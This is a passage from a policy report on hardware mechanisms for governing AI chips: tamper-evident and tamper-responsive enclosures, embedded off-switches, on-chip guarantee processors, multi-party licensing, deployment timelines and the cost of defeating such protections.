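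Cooling is another constraint, since a Blackwell GPU can give off 1,200 watts of heat. An air-cooled enclosure needs openings, which an attacker could use to insert tools. Petrie and Aarne suggest covering the openings with metal foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path inside. A liquid-cooled enclosure could have a heat exchanger in its wall.

A more advanced enclosure could reveal tampering between inspections. It would use a physically unclonable function (PUF), which derives a secret key from small irregularities in a material, such as a conductive mesh in the enclosure's walls. Cutting the mesh changes the key, so the device can no longer sign valid reports. A PUF needs no battery, but it may take seconds to recreate the key, so a fast attack could succeed before the device detected the damage.

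None of this would stop an overt adversary. A state that had left a treaty could cut the seals in front of the cameras and replace the guarantee processors with ordinary network cards, and its GPUs would keep working. If one technician needed an hour per server, 50 technicians could convert 2,000 servers with 16,000 GPUs in a 40-hour week. The other parties would learn of the violation quickly, but they would have to respond by political or other means. Preventing further use of the GPUs would require a tamper-responsive enclosure.

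Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to AI servers would take 2 to 10 person-years and that the methods could be deployed within one to three years. Companies have also begun to work on stronger enclosures. In a recruitment post, jonathan h says that TamperSec's product prevents even nanometer-scale changes to AI chips, but he gives no test results.

### Prototypes and tests

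The flexHEG report commissioned by ARIA mentions an existing prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements, but it gives no accuracy figures and describes no attempt to deceive the device. Related work suggests the measurement itself is not the difficult part. The Accelerated Computing research group (2025) describes PowerSensor3, an open-source device that measures current by intercepting a component's power cables.

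Power readings can also identify known programs. *Recognizing HPC Workloads* used external power measurements to tell apart programs from a standard set of supercomputer benchmarks. Its classifier's F1 score, which combines missed and false identifications, was 98 percent for one way of programming the benchmarks and 85 percent for another. But the programs were known in advance and, unlike in Kimpson's later GPU tests, nobody tried to disguise them.

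*FLI Response to BIS* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024) describes an early proof of concept by the Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security that ran a model in a protected environment on Intel CPUs. The model's owner could receive usage records and switch the model off remotely. The project tested software on existing security features and added no hardware. Its developers acknowledged that it was too slow to deploy as it stood.

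The ccAI prototype (Wang, 2025) is more similar to the Interlock. It protects a user's data by processing the PCIe packets that travel to and from an AI chip. This supports the idea that added hardware can handle such traffic, but a guarantee processor would also have to check compliance by an owner who wants to break the rules.

Lucid Computing, a company that develops verification tools, plans a test much closer to the designs above. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project to retrofit two servers, each with eight H100s, at a government-funded research institute. A new management module will start before the rest of the server, check other components' firmware and sign power readings. It will use an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. A programmable network card will monitor and restrict traffic,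 and confidential computing on the CPU and GPU will identify the loaded model. Another device in the cluster will compare all this evidence with the operator's signed description of the job and issue a receipt.

The institute will decide how to attack the system, and Lucid Computing will not see the test plan in advance. The institute's red team (specialists who act as attackers) plans to replace firmware, falsify power readings, look for hidden network routes and tamper with the hardware. The results are to be published even if they are negative. A good result would therefore be much more convincing than a demonstration by the company alone.

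One target is to estimate computing work from power use to within 10 percent, measured against H100 benchmarks. That would help catch a server running when it is supposed to be idle. However, an owner of 10,000 GPUs who could exploit the whole margin might hide the work of about 1,000. The system must also detect unauthorized moves of the GPUs and network traffic above agreed limits.

Lucid Computing has not yet reported results and says the system will not be secure enough for a treaty. It says that scaling from two servers to 100,000 GPUs is unsolved, and that the hardest parts are the number of added devices and proving that they are installed correctly. At eight GPUs per server, 100,000 GPUs would need 12,500 management modules. If each GPU also had its own network card, as in an NVL72, inspectors would have to account for another 100,000 devices.

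## Off-switches and guarantee processors built into new chips

Inspectors of a retrofitted data center have to confirm that thousands of added devices are still there and correctly connected. A chip designer could save them much of this work by building the guarantee into the chip, where an owner can't unplug it. One of the two main proposals, an embedded off-switch, controls only whether the chip may run. The other, a full flexHEG, also checks what the chip computes, so it needs a programmable processor and an enclosure to protect its keys.

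### How an embedded off-switch works

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout an AI chip. Each block performs a small but essential part of the chip's work and stops unless it has recently received authorization. Petrie chose this "deadman's switch" because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) instead proposes an outside monitor that sends a 64-byte message to disable or slow a GPU. That could help an operator stop an AI system in its own data center, but a smuggler could probably block the message.

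Authorization takes five steps.

1. When the chip powers on, each block sets its usage allowance to zero and generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
2. A management processor on the chip collects the nonces, and the owner passes them to the authorizer, such as a regulator.
3. The authorizer signs a license for each nonce with a private key and returns the licenses.
4. Each block checks its license with a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is valid and the license matches the current nonce, the block raises its allowance.
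5. The allowance falls by one with every operation the block performs. At zero, the block stops working.

The management processor and the owner's network don't have to be trustworthy, because they can only lose or delay a license. An old license is useless unless its nonce recurs. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each used two licenses a day for five years, the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matched any earlier one would be about 1 in 10^25.

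Each block can do very simple work. One block might send data left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. Without a license, the data goes nowhere. Other blocks could add numbers. Since one faulty part can spoil a whole computation, an attacker would have to unlock most of the blocks to use the chip. Petrie would also put the transistors for the license check right next to those for the essential work, so that anyone cutting into the circuit risks destroying the part they want to use.

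Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, to give owners time to restore a broken connection to the authorizer. This doesn't help a data center that loses power and its connection at the same time, because a restart sets every allowance back to zero and the chips can't resume work until new licenses arrive.

### Thousands of checks instead of one

Petrie's earlier firmware license relies on a few shared parts, such as the signature check at start-up, and an attacker who defeats one of them may be able to use the whole GPU. With embedded blocks, the attacker has to repeat the work thousands of times on every chip. Finished circuits are usually edited with a focused ion beam, but Petrie notes that the newest chips have features too small for most of these tools to resolve. Even if each edit took one minute, unlocking 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would take 100 million minutes, or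 about 190 years of machine time.

It is less clear how well the design resists glitching with voltage changes or a laser. Petrie argues that an attacker would have to glitch thousands of separate circuits, but they would not all have to fail at once. A block that wrongly accepts a license keeps its allowance until the allowance runs out or the block loses power, so an attacker could repeat the glitch to open more blocks. If each attempt fooled 1 percent of the remaining blocks, about 460 attempts would open 99 percent of all the blocks. Two of Petrie's countermeasures may therefore matter more than the number of blocks. Blocks can run their checks at random times, and detectors can reset a block's allowance when they sense a glitch.

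Copying a circuit 10,000 times also does not protect against a design flaw, since the same exploit would work on every copy on every chip. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several types of block, each controlling something essential.

| Type of block | How it recognizes a valid license | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Main design | Random nonce and public-key signature | A quantum computer might one day forge the signature |
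| No random numbers | Block ID, a counter in one-way memory, and a signature | Updating the counter needs an outside voltage that an attacker might cut off |
| No public-key signature | Random nonce and a secret key stored in the block | An attacker might extract the key |
| No cryptography | A secret list of 10,000 bits, of which each license must contain 50 | Each license reveals part of the list |

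The last type relies on the fewest assumptions but becomes less secure as more licenses are issued. After about 100 licenses over five years, an attacker who had recorded them all might know half of the list. To forge the next license, the attacker would still have to guess about 25 bits. At one guess per second, that would take about a year and yield roughly one more month of use.

### Circuit cost and what remains untested

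Most of a block's circuitry checks signatures. Published designs do this with about 9,000 logic gates, which Petrie converts to roughly 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 percent of them.

Communication may be a greater burden. A nonce is 16 bytes, so a chip with 10,000 blocks sends 160 kilobytes each time it requests licenses. Petrie's figure is about 10 kilobytes, which would fit a chip with several hundred blocks. With daily licenses, a cluster of 16,000 GPUs would send about 2.6 gigabytes of random numbers a day. Petrie notes that operators of isolated data centers may worry about secrets leaking this way, since encrypted data also looks random. Leaking the 810-gigabyte model from the earlier example would take more than 300 days even if a spy replaced every nonce, and replacing them all would also stop the GPUs. Smaller secrets,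 such as passwords, are a more realistic concern.

For a million such chips, the authorizer would also have to make 10 billion signatures a day, or about 116,000 per second, using keys that it must guard very carefully.

Petrie reports no prototype or simulation. His transistor count comes from other researchers' circuits, and his case for security is a list of possible attacks with countermeasures. His profile on the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's website lists hardware off-switches among his current projects but gives no results. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026) still described chips that need authorization as a proposal.

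A test chip would help show whether thousands of blocks would complicate the chip's layout, whether a defective block could stop an honest owner's GPU, and whether an attacker could run programs on only the unlocked parts. The attack might work because designers often let a chip run with some faulty units switched off. Petrie would have auditors check that every data path passes through several blocks.

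His design is mainly meant to stop a secret private project that has $1 billion and wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips, a budget of up to $100,000 per chip. Stopping a state that attacks the chips openly is a more ambitious goal, and nothing so far shows that the design would achieve it.

### A guarantee processor inside the chip

The off-switch affects a hospital's image analysis and a forbidden training run in the same way. To distinguish between them, a chip needs a guarantee processor with access to the workload. Petrie and Aarne consider the main chip the most secure place for that processor.

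A guarantee processor on a separate card exchanges signals with the GPU through connectors and wires on a circuit board. An attacker can reach these with fairly ordinary tools, read the signals and substitute false ones. If the processor is on the same die (piece of silicon) as the GPU, the wires between them are microscopic and lie under other layers. The attacker then has to open the package without breaking the chip, find the right wire and alter it with specialized equipment, and has to repeat this work for each chip.

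Putting the guarantee processor on the same die also makes the supply chain safer. The factory prints it with the same masks (stencils) as the rest of the chip, so thieves can't divert finished AI chips without it. A separate chiplet (a small die in the same package) would be easier to reuse with other AI chips, but its link to the main die would probably be more exposed.

A guarantee processor could also be built into the package's high-bandwidth memory, which holds the model's weights and which every leading AI chip needs. There it could take snapshots and recompute a random sample of the GPU's work without trusting the GPU. Today's memory has little or no programmable computing ability, but Petrie and Aarne report that major manufacturers, including Samsung, are trying to add some.

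Circuits spread throughout a chip, like Petrie's security blocks, are hard to remove but also hard for outsiders to inspect. For the flexHEG, Petrie and Aarne suggest a separate, clearly defined block whose design anyone can study, while the rest of the GPU's design stays secret. Designers could start from open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra for security hardware and seL4 for the core of an operating system. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing the block would take 10 to 40 person-years, not counting the work of fitting it into a particular GPU.

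Chip companies have little commercial reason to do that work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that when the same chip runs and verifies workloads, improving the security features may mean delaying or changing the whole product. Hardware-security academics interviewed for that report said companies rarely ask leading laboratories to attack their products.

### Enclosures that react to tampering

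The main version of the off-switch keeps no secrets on the chip, but a guarantee processor needs a private key to sign its statements. In the full flexHEG, a tamper-responsive enclosure protects this key. In one design, the enclosure's walls contain a winding conductor. The device constantly measures the conductor's electrical properties, which change if someone drills through it. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, voltage disturbances and unusual temperatures.

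The right response depends on what the attacker wants. If the aim is to steal a model, the device should erase its keys and data. Erasing them may not stop an owner who wants to use the GPU without any rules, so in that case the device has to disable the GPU permanently. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this:

- Charged capacitors could release a destructive surge into the chip. This doesn't require a new die.
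- Antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes forever, could put the chip into a state in which it no longer works. The designer has to build thousands or millions of them into the chip.
- A small electrical pulse could ignite nanothermite, a material that burns at very high temperatures, on the chip's surface. This is the most experimental option.

Speakers at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) described research on using commercially available products to make a GPU destroy itself, and said their method could be deployed immediately. Detecting an attack is probably harder than destroying the GPU, because the sensors must detect a skilled attacker in time without being triggered by ordinary faults. A cooling failure could set off the temperature sensors and make every GPU in a rack destroy itself.

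Manufacturers have used such enclosures for decades to protect cryptographic modules, small computers that store and use secret keys. The American standard FIPS 140 rates their physical defenses, with level 4 the highest. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices rated level 4 on sale, sold by IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public report that anyone had broken one.

This record is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how well the modules would withstand attacks by states. The manufacturers publish little about their defenses, and an intelligence agency that had broken a module would keep it secret. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is unknown. They also mention that researchers broke an older IBM module, the 4758. A team at the University of Cambridge extracted a key through a software weakness,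 without breaching the enclosure.

Heat makes it difficult to copy these enclosures for GPUs. A cryptographic module gives off little heat, so its maker can wrap it in protective material. If an enclosure for a Blackwell GPU passes between the chip and its cooler, all 1,200 watts of heat have to flow through it. With a protective layer that is 0.1 millimeters thick, covers 16 square centimeters and conducts heat about five times as well as ordinary plastic (1 watt per meter per degree), the chip would run 75°C hotter than without it. The same layer would make a 20-watt device of the same size only about 1°C hotter.

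Designers could instead put the cooler inside the enclosure, but the wall would then need openings, as on a retrofitted server. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, proposes protecting the whole data center with tamper-evident cameras and verifiable access control. These measures avoid the heat problem but can't disable the chips.

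### Problems that dedicated hardware leaves open

Even perfectly protected hardware could enforce the wrong rules. A chip can count operations, but Aarne and Petrie point out that misuse often depends on what people do with a result, not on the computation itself. The same biological model might help design a vaccine or a weapon. They therefore suggest giving the chip only a few clear prohibitions, such as a ban on training certain dangerous models, and having developers share verified safety tests for the rest.

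The guarantee processor's firmware could also contain flaws that affect every chip of its type. But Davidad says in *flexHEG* that HACMS, a DARPA project of the 2010s, showed that software can be written without exploitable bugs. The method HACMS used, formal verification, is more realistic for a small guarantee processor than for all the firmware on a GPU, though it doesn't protect against physical attacks.

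An off-switch's logic is part of the silicon, so if researchers find a flaw in a security block, only replacing the chip will fix it. A flexHEG can at least receive an update that corrects the flaw.

Sabotage during design or manufacture could defeat the hardware before anyone uses it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that several countries monitor the factories and take a random sample of finished devices apart. If inspectors examine one device in 1,000 and can recognize any alteration, their chance of finding at least one altered device depends strongly on the size of the plot:

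| Altered devices | Chance that inspectors examine at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% |

Sampling therefore protects fairly well against a huge training run on altered chips, but poorly against a thief who needs only a few. It also won't reveal a weakness in the official design, because every device will match the plans. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Rival governments could reduce this risk by designing the device together and justifying every choice. If each government instead built its own guarantee processor and they compared the outputs, they would still need a shared enclosure or several nested ones.

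Stolen authorization keys are an even greater danger to Petrie's off-switch than to his firmware license, because the off-switch's public keys are fixed in the circuits and can't be replaced after a theft. He again recommends requiring several keys, and would use different ones for each batch of chips to limit the damage. But the masks used to make the circuits also set these keys, so each batch would probably need at least one new mask.

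No guarantee covers chips that lack the hardware. Older GPUs would remain useful for years, and a country with its own factories could make new chips without a guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing AI chips, based on manufacturers' records, along with inspections of chip factories and data centers. They consider high coverage achievable because a few companies own most of the chips, but expect that nobody could rule out secret government data centers.

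### Coercion, sabotage and the need for several signatures

A government that can stop dangerous training can also threaten to stop a rival's hospitals, banks and military systems if they depend on the same chips. Hackers or spies could do the same. Petrie notes that destroying every copy of the authorization keys would permanently disable the chips. Keeping backups in several places reduces this danger but gives thieves more places to steal the keys from.

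The usual reply is that no single party would control the mechanism, because licenses and changes to a flexHEG's rules would both need signatures from several parties. This works well against a government that wants to impose a new restriction on its own. It works less well for an off-switch, because the chip stops when nobody acts. If a license needs k of n signatures, any n − k + 1 parties can stop the chip by refusing to sign. With five governments, the options look like this:

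| Signatures needed for a license | Governments that must refuse to stop a chip | Keys a thief must steal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |

Requiring more signatures protects against theft but makes coercion easier. Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement like the one in the first row, in which a license from any one of several major states is enough. A country could then keep its chips running as long as one of those states was willing to help, but each of those states could also license its own forbidden training run. Such an off-switch might stop smugglers but could not enforce a treaty against the states that hold the keys.

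A flexHEG that checks rules faces a similar problem when its firmware expires. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, all the approving states must sign each new version before the old one expires, so one state could make all the chips lock down by refusing to sign. A state that had secretly found a way to unlock its own chips would have a strong reason to refuse.

Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the old version. That group could also abuse this power by publicly agreeing to stricter rules and then secretly extending the old ones for some of its own data centers. Attestation would expose this on declared chips, but not on chips that a state had reported as lost. The 2024 interim report proposes another safeguard, a permanent baseline that would let ordinary uses continue. Aarne and Petrie expect this to be very difficult to build into early versions.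 Petrie and Aarne warn that a flaw in the permanent rules might be impossible to fix without the owners' cooperation.

Smaller countries would get less protection from any of these arrangements. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand a veto and suggest that smaller ones share a collective vote. A country without its own veto would have to trust the others not to agree on rules that slow down the chips or models it uses most. Signatures also don't protect anyone from a hidden function that bypasses them, so the reply also depends on the inspections of designs and factories.

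Within one country, there may be no second party. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported on an American bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow dangerous models. A company that received such an order could challenge it in court while its computers kept running. If the department also controlled the chips' licenses, it could stop issuing them. Aarne and Petrie suggest limiting this power with a mechanism that only checks whether a chip is close enough to an approved server, so the authority can't single out individual owners in the same place.

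Governments can avoid most of these dangers by using the guarantee processor only for verification, since no one could then stop a chip by withholding a license. A state could still leave the agreement at any time, but Aarne and Petrie think this might make the agreement more stable, because the other states could respond immediately without first unlocking their own chips.

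## Security and deployment time compared

Guarantees built into new chips are the hardest to remove, but they don't cover the chips already in data centers. The quicker options cover those chips but are somewhat less secure. The times in this table start when serious work begins, and most are untested estimates. For the last two options, the times run until older chips no longer matter for frontier AI, meaning the largest and most capable models.

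| Option | What it verifies | Does it enforce rules? | GPUs already sold? | Time to deployment | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage license in firmware | Running time only | Yes, by halting the GPU | Yes, if owners install it | About 1 year at best | Firmware flaws, and owners who decline |
| Location reporting | Rough location at the time of a check | No | Mostly | Basic reports now, timed checks in about 1 year | GPUs that nobody enrolls |
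| Signed workload logs | Code and data loaded in a recorded session | Rarely | Yes, from Hopper on | Now, if auditors read the logs | Work outside the session |
| Rule-checking firmware | Computation on each GPU | Possibly | Yes | 2–4 years | Secret code and a poor view of network traffic |
| Added guarantee hardware | Traffic, power use and cluster layout | Only while attached | Yes | 1–3 years for seals, 2–4 for processors | Owners can remove it |
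| Embedded off-switch | Nothing about the workload | Yes | No | 3.7–7.9 years | Stolen keys and permanent flaws |
| FlexHEG in new chips | Computation, data and other claims | Optional | No | 3.7–7.9 years | Unproven enclosure |

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative" and found a similar pattern. Cloud companies can already use their billing records to see who rents large numbers of chips. But the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as reliable metering of computation on the chip, are the least mature.

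### Which option suits which setting

CNAS distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. The ratings below apply this distinction to four uses and are judgments, not test results.

| Option | Export control | Domestic oversight | Verifying a treaty | Enforcing a treaty against open defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage license in firmware | Some use against theft | Useful if the law requires it | Little use | Fails |
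| Location reporting | Best early option | Helps to keep a register | Helps to keep a register | Only gives warning |
| Signed workload logs | Limited | Good for declared chips | Stopgap, with seals | Only gives warning |
| Rule-checking firmware | Limited | Good, once it exists | Weak unless rivals can inspect it | Fails |
| Added guarantee hardware | Hard to inspect abroad | Good | Best stopgap | Fails once removed |
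| Embedded off-switch | Potentially strong | More than most rules need | Little use | Possible but unproven |
| FlexHEG in new chips | Potentially strong | Strong | Strong if all sides trust it | Possible but unproven |

Export controls have to deal with both hidden and open violations. A buyer who plans to smuggle GPUs has to look honest until the GPUs have crossed the border, but can then break every seal openly. American inspectors can't visit the data center where the GPUs end up. The early options are therefore mainly useful for detecting that chips have gone missing.

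*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes checks that the American government or exporters could introduce in about a year. Timed location checks would come first, and a suspicious result would lead to a video walkthrough or a visit. Timed checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and an owner might fake a video with AI. Exporters could also search corporate records for front companies before a sale. Avellar acknowledges that these methods detect violations without stopping them, but argues that a check is worth having if it makes evasion more expensive. That standard is reasonable for location reporting, which costs little and leaves existing export bans in place.

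Existing GPUs are easiest to use for domestic oversight, because a company would have trouble hiding a large effort to cheat. Signed logs combined with compute accounting would make false reporting difficult. Ansari suggests that regulators could start with the performance counters already in GPUs. This is the cheapest approach to metering but the weakest against a dishonest owner, because the counters were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces. Ansari would reserve enclosed guarantee processors for uses that need more assurance.

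A treaty is harder to verify because the suspected cheat may be a state with its own hardware specialists. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with a "better-than-nothing" standard based on existing technology, but they doubt that commercial security designs would be good enough in the long run. Chip companies usually prepare for weaker attackers than a state and hurry to release products, while their customers have little ability to judge security. Seals, cameras and added guarantee hardware would probably be the best stopgap because rival governments could help design and inspect them.

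The stopgap might not need to catch every violation. Petrie and colleagues describe a simple game-theoretic model of states deciding whether to leave an agreement and race for dominance. The agreement is stable under three conditions:

- Early detection limits a defector's chance of winning the race to 75 percent.
- States expect at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if they develop AI without coordination.
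- Winning is worth no more than about 1.5 times as much to a state as the existing balance of power.

If a catastrophe and a lost race both count as zero, defecting at these limits is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as staying in the agreement, which is worth 1. If faster detection cut the defector's chance of winning from 75 to 60 percent, the value of defecting would fall to 0.81. A fallible system that reports a violation within weeks could therefore protect a treaty better than a very secure one that inspectors read once a year.

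No option for existing GPUs can enforce a treaty against a state that has openly abandoned it. Only an off-switch or a tamper-responsive flexHEG is meant to do so, and nobody has shown that either can.

### What it costs to defeat 10,000 GPUs

An example with assumed numbers illustrates the security gap. Suppose an owner wants to unlock 10,000 GPUs worth $30,000 each, or $300 million in total. If a physical attack costs $500 per GPU in labor and equipment and ruins 5 percent of the GPUs, the owner spends $5 million on the work and loses 500 GPUs worth $15 million. The total is $20 million, or about 7 percent of the fleet's value, before the cost of developing the attack.

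With the ruined GPUs included, the earlier formula for an attack's cost becomes F + n × (c + p × V), where p is the share of GPUs ruined and V the value of each. Stronger physical protection raises both the work per GPU (c) and the share ruined:

| Assumed attack on 10,000 GPUs | Work per GPU | Share ruined | Cost before development | Share of fleet value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical, weak protection | $500 | 5% | $20 million | 7% |
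| Physical, moderate protection | $5,000 | 20% | $110 million | 37% |
| Physical, strong protection | $10,000 | 50% | $250 million | 83% |
| Firmware flaw | Almost nothing | Almost none | Almost nothing | Almost 0% |

Breaking the guarantee in the first row adds 7 percent to the cost, which would not deter many owners. By comparison, Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers could tolerate guarantees that add about 5 percent to the cost of a data center if regulations required them. In the third row, the attacker loses most of the fleet's value and ends up with only 5,000 working GPUs.

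The number of GPUs hardly affects the cost of exploiting a firmware flaw. If finding the flaw costs $20 million, exploiting it costs about as much as the weak physical attack on 10,000 GPUs. On 100,000 GPUs, the physical attack costs $200 million, while exploiting the flaw still costs about $20 million. An enclosure would raise only the cost of the physical attack.

The most important inputs are unknown, including the cost of defeating each additional enclosure, the share of GPUs that an attack would ruin, and the price of finding a usable flaw in Nvidia's firmware. The calculation shows which kind of attack costs more as the fleet grows, but not whether a particular GPU is secure enough.

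### How long older chips would matter

Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 1 to 4 years to add guarantee hardware to all leading chip designs. Another 2.7 to 3.9 years would pass before the older generation stopped being useful for frontier development. The full transition would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work. If Nvidia began in January 2027, it would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034.

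Ansari cites a similar estimate of 5.5 to 8 years, with 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide deployment. This provides only limited confirmation of the first estimate, because Onni Aarne co-wrote both source reports.

The figure of 2.7 to 3.9 years depends on how quickly new chips outnumber old ones. Petrie and Aarne used data from the research institute Epoch AI, which showed the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips growing about 2.3-fold a year. More recent data suggest slightly faster growth. Epoch AI reported on October 29, 2026, that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This measures sales rather than the installed total, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total will eventually grow at that rate too.

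Growth could also slow. Epoch AI sees some signs of this, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Companies already spend almost $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and other capital goods, so sales can't keep multiplying forever. The next table shows what share of all computing power would still lack a guarantee if every new chip had one from a certain date and nobody retired old chips.

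| Years after the change | 1.5-fold yearly growth | 2.3-fold | 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 43% | 40% |
| 2 | 44% | 19% | 16% |
| 3 | 30% | 8% | 6% |

At 2.3-fold growth, the older chips' share falls to 11 percent in 2.7 years and to 4 percent in 3.9. At 2.5-fold growth, the same declines would take about 2.5 and 3.5 years, shortening the total to between 3.5 and 7.5 years. At 1.5-fold growth, they would take 5.5 and 8 years, lengthening the total to between 6.5 and 12. A slowdown in chip sales would therefore change the total far more than the correction from the new data.

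A small share can still be a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the AI chips sold so far at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. One percent of that is 150,000 H100s, which could perform 10^25 FLOP in about two days at the training speed used earlier. Displacement therefore works for rules about the frontier, which moves upward as computing power grows, but does much less for a fixed limit such as the AI Act's threshold, which older chips can exceed for as long as they work.

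Older chips will probably lose importance first at the leading AI companies. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic are adding computing power faster than the world as a whole, and that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the top laboratories. Chips without guarantees would last longest outside those laboratories, where a regulator knows the owners least well.

Whether new hardware would arrive in time depends on when governments need it. CNAS warned in January 2024 that the need for highly effective controls could become acute within several years if AI capabilities and risks kept growing at the pace of 2022 and 2023. If that happens in 2028, location checks, signed logs and seals could be in place and rule-checking firmware might be ready just in time, but most chips would lack any hardware that nobody has started to build. If governments don't need strict controls until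 2035, even the slow end of the 3.7 to 7.9 year range would leave enough time if work started in 2027.

Delay could also make hardware-level governance impractical. Ansari argues that it is practical only while a few companies and countries control the manufacture of advanced chips, and that this period may last about as long as the development work.

### The case for starting with firmware

In 2024 Petrie argued for releasing a firmware license first and moving to more secure hardware later. The argument depends on how much of the early work carries over, what governments and companies would learn from it, and whether partial coverage is worth having.

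Petrie would give both versions the same license format, so that a regulator could keep the same process for approving owners. Much of that process should carry over, including the register of chips, the checks on applicants and the protection of signing keys. The license file may not carry over, because an embedded off-switch needs thousands of licenses per chip instead of one. The version in which a GPU sends a new request each time it starts is closer to the off-switch and would be better practice for it.

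A license is also poor preparation for hardware that checks workloads. Confidential computing is a more useful starting point. Petrie and Aarne expect that automated checks written for it would probably also work on dedicated hardware, if that hardware had access to the same information about the workload.

Early use should also reveal practical problems. Petrie and colleagues suggest starting with confidential computing, modified network cards, and simple locks, seals and cameras. These would provide data on security and reliability. Governments could then require an improved version in certain data centers, and states would rely on it to check each other only later. Avellar similarly sees export controls as a chance to test methods that a future AI agreement might need.

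This part of the argument is convincing for everyday operation. Governments could learn from a trial how often honest owners fail a check, how long repairs to sealed hardware take, and what happens when a license arrives late. They would learn less about how well the system resists a hostile state, because that state would save any flaw it found for later use.

The case for partial cover is that many chips would otherwise have no guarantee during the transition to new hardware, which *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also expects to be long. A firmware update could narrow this gap, and Aarne and Petrie hope that owners could also return some older chips for retrofitting. But owners of smuggled GPUs would not install the update, so partial cover is most useful for rules about well-known developers and least useful for finding hidden clusters.

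### Three ways an early version could backfire

A weak guarantee could do harm if governments trusted it too much. For example, a government might lift an export ban on GPUs with a firmware license, the incentive that Petrie proposed for manufacturers. If an importing state found a flaw a year later, the GPUs would already be in its data centers and the seller could not recall them, so the government would be worse off than if it had kept the ban.

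CNAS's plan to leave the most hostile settings until last partly addresses the problem, and export licenses could depend on both the destination and the chip's security features. This would work if governments kept to the sequence, but chip companies would have strong reasons to lobby them to skip steps. It would be safer to use firmware only as an additional precaution for sales that the government would approve anyway. Manufacturers would then have much less incentive to develop the firmware, so the law would have to require it.

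An early version might also reduce the pressure to build better hardware. A manufacturer could point to its firmware as proof of compliance, and a government that had announced a solution might lose interest. If serious work on hardware began only after a two-year firmware trial, the 3.7 to 7.9 years would become 5.7 to 9.9. Governments could avoid this by starting both projects together and setting an end date for accepting firmware alone. CNAS proposes "advance export market commitments", which promise chip companies future access to certain markets if they add specified security features. A promise limited to tamper-resistant hardware would exclude companies that offered only firmware.

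The remaining worry is that attackers would get early practice. They could study the license check, learn how the manufacturer writes and signs its code, and find flaws that also exist in the next generation. But H100s are already on sale, so a state can examine most of their security features today. Defenders would also gain practice. Petrie suggests that manufacturers pay the rewards for reported flaws, which would give them a reason to write secure code from the start. Aarne and Petrie propose letting outside researchers obtain randomly chosen devices to attack. These measures can't force a state to reveal the flaws it has found, so designers of later hardware should reuse as little of the early code as possible.

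These risks are a reason to limit what a firmware guarantee is used for, but they don't seem serious enough to justify waiting for new hardware. False confidence is the most worrying risk because a chip sale is hard to reverse.

### What inspections and intelligence add

A weak mechanism is more useful if an owner who wants to defeat it must also deceive inspectors. Aarne and Petrie propose a register of chips and random visits to check that each chip is still with its owner and shows no signs of tampering. Devices could also log when they were switched off, and the owner would have to explain any gaps, because technicians might have used that time to alter the hardware.

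At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have about 1,750 interruptions a year. An owner could try to pass off the 500 GPUs ruined in the first attack above as ordinary breakdowns, or report working GPUs as broken and move them elsewhere. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie propose that owners send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction.

Visits are expensive, and few governments have enough inspectors. Avellar reports that BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and that even the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for fiscal year 2027 would not fully solve the problem. Exporters and BIS-accredited private auditors could do some of the work, but no accreditation system exists yet.

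Inspectors would also miss someone exploiting a firmware flaw. Intelligence agencies have a better chance of discovering it because the people responsible have to find the flaw, keep it secret and run the forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie suggest that agencies could watch for AI researchers who suddenly change their habits, unexplained buildings in satellite images, and companies that look like fronts. Agencies have similarly helped nuclear inspectors by identifying undeclared sites.

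Petrie and Aarne also cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a treaty that made cheating less attractive without perfect verification. The convention is a poor precedent because it has no formal inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons program for years after joining. Imperfect checks can deter a state only if they have a real chance of exposing its cheating.

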